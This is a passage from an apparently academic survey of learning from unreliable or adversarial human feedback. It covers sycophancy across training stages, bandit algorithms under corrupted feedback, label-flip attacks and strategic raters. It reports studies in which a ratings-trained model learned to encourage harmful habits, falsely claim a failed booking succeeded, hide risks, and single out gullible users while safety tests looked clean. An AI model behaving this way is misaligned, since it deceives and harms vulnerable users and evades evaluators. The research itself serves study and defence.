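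Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training in which a model learns to imitate example responses, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. After preference training, one model, SmolLM3, gave up correct answers under pressure from a user less often (48.0%, down from 53.4%).

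A later stage sometimes had a larger effect. OLMo 3 agreed with the user's stated opinion on 81.8% of questions after preference training and 93.5% in the final model. The training stage between these two measurements used automatically checked rewards, so raters' approval of agreeable responses can't directly explain the rise.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier study found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, but that the result did not hold for OpenAI's models of that kind.

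Yang and colleagues' results are compatible with Wen and colleagues', because the two groups studied different things. The three open models learned their preferences from recorded labels, so they had less chance to discover by trial and error what persuades a rater. The imitation stage may also pass on raters' tastes indirectly. OpenAI says its example responses come from people or existing models, and an existing model may already have learned to please raters.

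### Targeting susceptible users

A language model can give different answers to different people, so it can mislead some without misleading everyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model learns directly from its users' ratings.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to behave safely. In each round it talked to simulated users, other language models rated the conversations on the users' behalf, and the researchers trained it on the clearest thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Harmful habits appeared within a few rounds:

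- When users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, the model learned to encourage it.
- When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about a risky action, it learned to leave out the dangers.
- When users asked political questions, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

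In those runs every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made most users in the therapy setting reward sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise those users and encouraged only them. It could recognise them because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

Such targeting barely changes the average rating. Suppose 2% of users approve of harmful advice 90% of the time and sound advice 30% of the time, while the other 98% approve of harmful advice 10% of the time and sound advice 80% of the time. A model that has to treat everyone alike will learn to give sound advice, which gets 79% approval overall, compared with about 12% for harmful advice. A model that can tell the groups apart effectively has two teachers and can learn to give each group the advice it prefers.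 Giving harmful advice to the 2% raises overall approval only from 79.0% to 80.2%.

Standard tests often showed little or no increase in sycophancy or toxicity. Mixing ordinary safety examples into training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using other language models to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

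Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting. Real users may also give fewer clues about how susceptible they are. The experiment shows that a model trained this way can find and exploit a small group of susceptible users, but it can't show how common such users are in practice.

Replacing human raters with language models wouldn't remove the problem, because models can be influenced too. Wu also swapped the earlier choices of 15 models acting as judges. Most detected the swap when their earlier reasoning was still available. Without it, the share of missed swaps rose from near zero to over 50%, and under explicit social pressure nearly all the models accepted the false choice.

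### Which preferences should count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that if a model changes what a person wants and then gives it to them, nobody can say whether it has satisfied their preferences without first deciding which preferences count.

They describe a person by a state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and write R_θ for how a person in that state would rate events. The system's actions can change θ. If one way of behaving is best under R_θ for every state the person could reach, there is no conflict. Otherwise, an instruction to satisfy the person's preferences doesn't determine what the system should do.

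In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first at −100. But seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original views and is glad it stopped. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it has at least three steps.

Most people would object to this, but we can't tell why from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a case where the influence seems good, such as a tutor persuading a reluctant pupil to do mathematics until the pupil comes to enjoy it.

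They compare eight objectives and find a problem with each:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | the person's at each moment | rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | the person's at the end, applied to everything | ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | the person's at the start | can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | those the person would have had without the system | gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
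| Constrained real-time | the person's at each moment, but the system must not alter how they change | may leave the system little it can do |
| Myopic | the person's right now, ignoring the future | can still reward harmful influence, and limits what the system can achieve |
| Privileged | one set chosen as correct | somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | all those the person could come to have | often permits only doing nothing |

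Using the initial preferences does not safely remove every reason for influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with two possible states, that a system with a long enough horizon will change the person if doing so raises the long-run average rating. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation, but it also makes the system ignore delayed harm. For example, a system that plans only one step ahead will always choose misleading headlines, because they win clicks immediately and lose readers' trust only later.

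Carroll and colleagues match these objectives to existing methods. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Standard RLHF can resemble the final objective, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. It can also count as myopic, because it optimises only one response at a time. The match is loose and depends on how one describes the training.

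The unambiguous-improvement objective is the most cautious. It allows only behaviour that every reachable version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no system. It then rules out any option if another permitted option is better for one version and no worse for the others. In Bob's case, this leaves only doing nothing.

All these results assume that the system knows a person's possible preferences and how its actions would change them. A developer would have to estimate both from ratings that the system may already have influenced. Several of the objectives also require knowing how the person would have changed without the system, which is hard to determine for someone who uses a chatbot every day.

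## A teacher who sets out to mislead

The teachers discussed so far err because of things such as slips, fatigue or a liking for flattery. A hostile teacher may know the learner's update rule and choose each reply to do the most damage.

A teacher can easily mislead a reward–inaction learner. Suppose a learner with a = 0.05 starts with answers A and B at equal probability. For 270 steps, the teacher approves B and disapproves A. Each approval multiplies A's probability by 0.95, which brings it down to about one in a million. The teacher then switches to approving A and disapproving B. The learner keeps giving B, but its probabilities don't change because the rule ignores disapproval. It can recover only by giving A, which it now does about once in a million steps.

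Over 10,000 steps, this learner will almost certainly receive only about 256 approvals, while always answering A would have received 9,730. The loss grows by nearly one with every further step. The teacher can do the same over a million steps by extending the first phase to only about 360 steps. A smaller step size only means the teacher needs a longer first phase.

If the teacher can predict which of two answers the learner will give next, it can disapprove of that answer and approve of the other. The learner then never wins approval, even though one of the two answers was the approved one at least half the time. The learner therefore has to keep choosing partly at random.

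### How Exp3 works

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, make no assumption about how the teacher decides. Before the first step, the teacher assigns each of K answers a reward between 0 and 1 for every step. The learner sees only the reward of the answer it gives. Their algorithm, Exp3, is the one that Besbes and colleagues later restarted at intervals to follow changing teachers. It has one parameter, γ, and works as follows:

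1. Every answer i starts with a weight wᵢ of 1.
2. The learner gives answer i with probability pᵢ = (1 − γ) wᵢ/(w₁ + … + w_K) + γ/K.
3. It hears the reward x and divides it by pᵢ to get an estimate for that answer. The estimate for every other answer is 0.
4. It multiplies the weight of the answer it gave by e^(γ × estimate/K), then returns to step 2.

An answer's weight is therefore exponential in its estimated total reward, so the learner soon favours an answer that keeps doing better than the rest.

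The division in step 3 makes up for how rarely the learner gives some answers. If it gives A 1% of the time and A always earns a reward of 1, the estimate for A is 100 about once in 100 steps and 0 otherwise, which averages 1. Under reward–inaction, a rare answer gains very little on average because approvals for it are infrequent. Exp3 corrects for this by weighting each approval in inverse proportion to the probability of giving that answer.

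The γ/K term in step 2 forces exploration. It stops any answer's probability from falling below γ/K, so the learner keeps trying answers that did badly at first. It also caps the estimates at K/γ, so a single reply can multiply a weight by at most e, or about 2.7.

Auer and colleagues define regret as the total reward of the best single answer, chosen with hindsight, minus the learner's total. They prove that Exp3's expected regret is at most

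(e − 1)γG + (K ln K)/γ

where G is the best answer's total reward. The proof follows the sum of the weights. Apart from a small correction, this sum can grow only as fast as the learner collects rewards. But it can't be smaller than the weight of the best answer, which grows with that answer's total reward, so the learner can't fall far behind.

A larger γ raises the first term and lowers the second. Since G is at most the number of steps T, the best choice of γ gives

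regret ≤ 2.63 √(KT ln K)

With two answers and 10,000 steps, γ is about 0.9% and Exp3's regret bound is about 309, or 0.03 a step. Against the teacher who defeated reward–inaction, Exp3's regret is about 200 on the average path, compared with about 9,500 for reward–inaction. Exp3 still gives A about 23% of the time after the first 270 steps, so it has little learning to reverse.

No learner can do much better in the worst case. If T is at least K, then for any learner, some assignment of rewards causes an expected regret of at least √(KT)/20. Worst-case regret therefore grows at least as fast as the square root of time.

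The 309 is an average over the learner's own random choices. Auer and colleagues note that the regret of a single run might be much larger, as high as T^(3/4), which is 1,000 here. Their variant, Exp3.P, gives extra weight to answers whose estimates are uncertain. Its guarantee covers individual runs, but the bound is looser, at about 2,700 with 95% confidence.

### What the bound does not promise

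A learner with low regret can still often be wrong, even by the teacher's standards. Suppose the teacher approves only of B for 5,000 steps and only of A for the next 5,000. A learner that always gave the same answer would win 5,000 approvals. Exp3 wins about that many in the first half, so it can give the wrong answer for most of the second half and still meet its regret bound. To do nearly as well as a best answer that changes, a learner needs the methods for changing teachers.

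The comparison also holds the rewards fixed. If the learner's answers influence the teacher, the bound therefore doesn't show what the teacher would have approved of had the learner always answered differently.

The most serious limit is that regret is calculated from the rewards the teacher reports. Like the classical automata, Exp3 learns to favour the answer the teacher rewards most, so a teacher who always approves of "Sydney" and rejects "Canberra" can teach it the wrong capital of Australia while its regret stays low.

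A cleverer algorithm would not help, just as it would not with the two classrooms whose teachers behaved identically. Suppose that in one world Canberra is the capital and the teacher lies, that in another Sydney is the capital and the teacher is honest, and that each reply is equally likely in both. A learner will end up saying "Canberra" with the same probability q in both worlds. It is right with probability q in the first and 1 − q in the second, so in at least one of them it does no better than a coin toss.

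This two-worlds argument holds no matter how much feedback or computing power the learner has. It fails only if an assumption or outside information rules out one of the worlds, as the known endpoints did in the search along a line.

A related problem arises even if the teacher is always right during training. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, compare a model that reports its own beliefs with one that predicts what the evaluator will accept. As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, both models give the same answers and get the same feedback. Their answers differ later, on questions that the evaluator would get wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest model. They don't establish how likely training is to produce the other model, and their theorem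 doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings.

### A limited number of false replies

One way to rule out worlds is to limit how often the teacher can lie. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) is motivated by cases such as fake reviews, where most of the feedback is genuine. In its model, the teacher is stationary, but an adversary can falsify some of the replies, up to a total amount C called the corruption budget. If each reply is either approval or disapproval, the adversary can falsify replies in at most C steps.

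Exp3 already has a guarantee in this setting, at least if the adversary picks the false replies in advance. These replies can change any answer's total reward, and the learner's own total, by at most C each, so the learner's expected regret in the earlier example, measured by the true rewards, is at most 309 + 2C. But the 309 term grows with √T even if nobody lies, while the regret of the best learners for honest, stationary teachers grows only with log T.

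Those faster learners are easy to mislead. One of them tries the answers in turn and permanently drops any answer that is clearly behind. Falsifying a number of early replies proportional to log T can make it drop the best answer, so it can lock in on a worse one even though it keeps careful records.

Lykouris and colleagues first make this learner more cautious. After n tries of an answer, C false replies can shift its average by at most C/n, so the learner adds C/n to its margin of error before it drops any answer. This works, but the learner needs C in advance, and the wider margin makes it slower to drop bad answers even when every reply is honest.

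Their main method doesn't need to know C. It runs about log T copies of the learner and uses each copy half as often as the one before. A copy that acts once in C steps gets about one false reply on average, so it is slow but reliable. Whenever a slower copy drops an answer, all the faster copies drop it too. The fast copies keep regret low if the teacher is honest, and the slow ones correct them if it isn't.

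*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improved on this, again without needing to know C. According to a comparison in Di, He and Gu (2024), *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, the worst-case bound fell from K^1.5 × C√T to √(KT) + KC, ignoring constants and logarithms. With two answers, 10,000 steps and 100 false replies, the first formula gives about 28,000, which is more than the number of steps, and the second gives about 340.

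The loss must grow at least in proportion to C. Lykouris and colleagues show this with an example in which one answer always deserves approval and another never does. If the adversary makes the two look identical for C steps, the learner can only guess during those steps, as in the two-worlds situation, and loses C/2 on average. This loss becomes negligible over a long run if C stays fixed, but if the adversary falsifies a constant 1% of replies, C grows with T and the loss per step never disappears.

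### False preference labels

Di and colleagues extend corruption budgets to duelling bandits, which learn from comparisons. The adversary sees both responses and the true label before deciding whether to flip it. If the responses' scores depend linearly on d known features, regret over T comparisons is at most about

(d√T + dC)/κ

and no learner can improve on this formula in general, apart from logarithmic factors. Here κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score differences into preference probabilities. In the Bradley–Terry model this curve flattens out for large differences. If scores can differ by up to 4, which corresponds to a 98% preference, 1/κ is about 57. Di and colleagues found a way to remove κ from the √T part for this model, but not from the part that depends on C, because the adversary can save its flips for the clearest comparisons.

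Their method gives less weight to a comparison if the learner has little other evidence about the features in which the two responses differ, because a false label would otherwise do the most damage in such comparisons.

The learner must decide in advance how many flips to tolerate. Tolerating about √T flips does not make the loss grow at a faster rate, but √T is only 1% of the labels when T is 10,000 and 0.1% when T is a million. If the adversary flips more labels than the learner tolerates, the guarantee allows a loss proportional to time. Di and colleagues cite a proof by He and colleagues that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable when the adversary sees the learner's choice first. The adversary in Lykouris and colleagues' work knows only the probability of each answer, which is why their learner did not need to know C.

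False labels do more harm when developers care most about rare bad outcomes. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) train a learner to do well on the worst fraction α of its attempts. The part of their bound due to false labels also grows in proportion to C, but with an extra factor of 1/α. If developers focus on the worst 5%, that part becomes 20 times as large, while the ordinary part becomes about 4.5 times as large.

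Preference labels often come in a fixed dataset, so the adversary's budget is the share of labels it can alter. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) let an adversary alter any fraction ε of the comparisons. When the data cover every kind of response well, their method looks for the scores that best fit some fraction 1 − ε of the labels and ignores the rest. The loss is then roughly proportional to ε. With weaker coverage, it is proportional to √ε or ε^(1/4), so halving the loss requires cutting the share of false labels to a quarter or a sixteenth of its size.

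More data of the same quality can't remove this loss. Suppose raters prefer A to B 50.5% of the time in one world and 49.5% in another. An adversary who can reverse 1% of the labels can make the first world look exactly like the second, however many labels there are. Random flips at the same rate would still leave A ahead.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives a method that limits how far a given number of flipped labels can move a DPO-trained model from the one that clean labels would have produced. The bound is proved for a simplified model with linear features. The method removes or downweights the comparisons whose reversal would affect training most, without trying to identify false labels. Part of the bound comes from the information this discards, so the method can move the model away from the clean-label result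 even when no labels are flipped.

### Raters who want their own way

Some raters may misreport their preferences to make the model suit them, rather than to make it fail. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that annotators have a reason to do this once they understand how developers combine their labels.

In the earlier example with three responses, the reward model ranked B first, although 60% of people valued A most. Suppose slightly more than 10% of people, all of whom value A most, falsely say that they prefer C to B. B's average win rate drops from 65% to below 60%, and A now ranks first. The lie raises average satisfaction, because A has the highest average value.

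A rater who lies can also make the overall outcome worse. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters. One response is worth 0.5 to each rater, and the other is worth 0.75 to the first rater and nothing to the second. If both are truthful, a method that maximises total value chooses the first response. But if the first rater pretends to dislike the quality that the second rater values, the method chooses the other response. The first rater gains 0.25, the second loses 0.5, and the total falls from 1 to 0.75. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can reduce the average value from near its maximum to almost nothing.

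A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case, however many labels it has. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, by which, roughly, a strategyproof rule must either obey one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

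Obeying one person can give a poor result for the group. Suppose each of ten raters has a favourite response that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and another response is worth 0.99 to everybody. Obeying any one rater, even one picked at random, gives an average value of 0.1, compared with 0.99 for the response they all value.

The theorem allows for any combination of preferences and responses, so a narrower setting can avoid its conclusion. Kleine Buening and colleagues fit separate scores for each rater and take the median of the raters' weights on each feature. If three raters give brevity weights of 1, 2 and 6, the median is 2 and the average is 3. If the third rater claims a weight of 60, the average rises to 21 but the median stays at 2. The method then chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic scores consistent with the data.

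Under their assumptions, a rater's possible gain from lying shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater. When raters are truthful, the loss in average value is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

times factors that depend on coverage. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. Four times as many raters need 16 times as many comparisons each to keep the second term the same.

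One assumption is that the model can adjust each feature independently. That is doubtful for language, where adding detail usually makes a response longer. Another is that the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows. This wouldn't hold in the college admissions example, where mentioning grants was worth −1 to 80% of users and +20 to the rest. The median is −1, so the model would still leave the grants out.

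Other researchers have relaxed the requirement or changed the problem. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) replaces strict strategyproofness with a limit on how much a group can gain by misreporting. Each group cares only about how often the model gives its favourite response, and its best strategy includes naming that favourite truthfully.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) ask how to combine people's preferences, leaving aside the problem of estimating them from noisy labels. They show that two rules are strategyproof and choose the best outcome whenever everyone agrees. One rule holds a separate vote on each choice between two responses, and the other follows the preferences of a randomly chosen person. Under the first rule, each vote counts only for or against a response, so exaggerating doesn't help,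 but the rule also can't account for a minority that cares far more than the majority.

Developers could also pay raters to be honest. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that pays each rater according to how well their ranking agrees with those of other raters. Under several standard models of how people form rankings, telling the truth is then the best strategy, even for raters who dislike risk, and nobody needs to know the correct ranking. But a rater who cares more about steering the model than about the money may accept a smaller payment in return for influence. The scheme also rewards sincere mistakes that most raters share, such as believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia.
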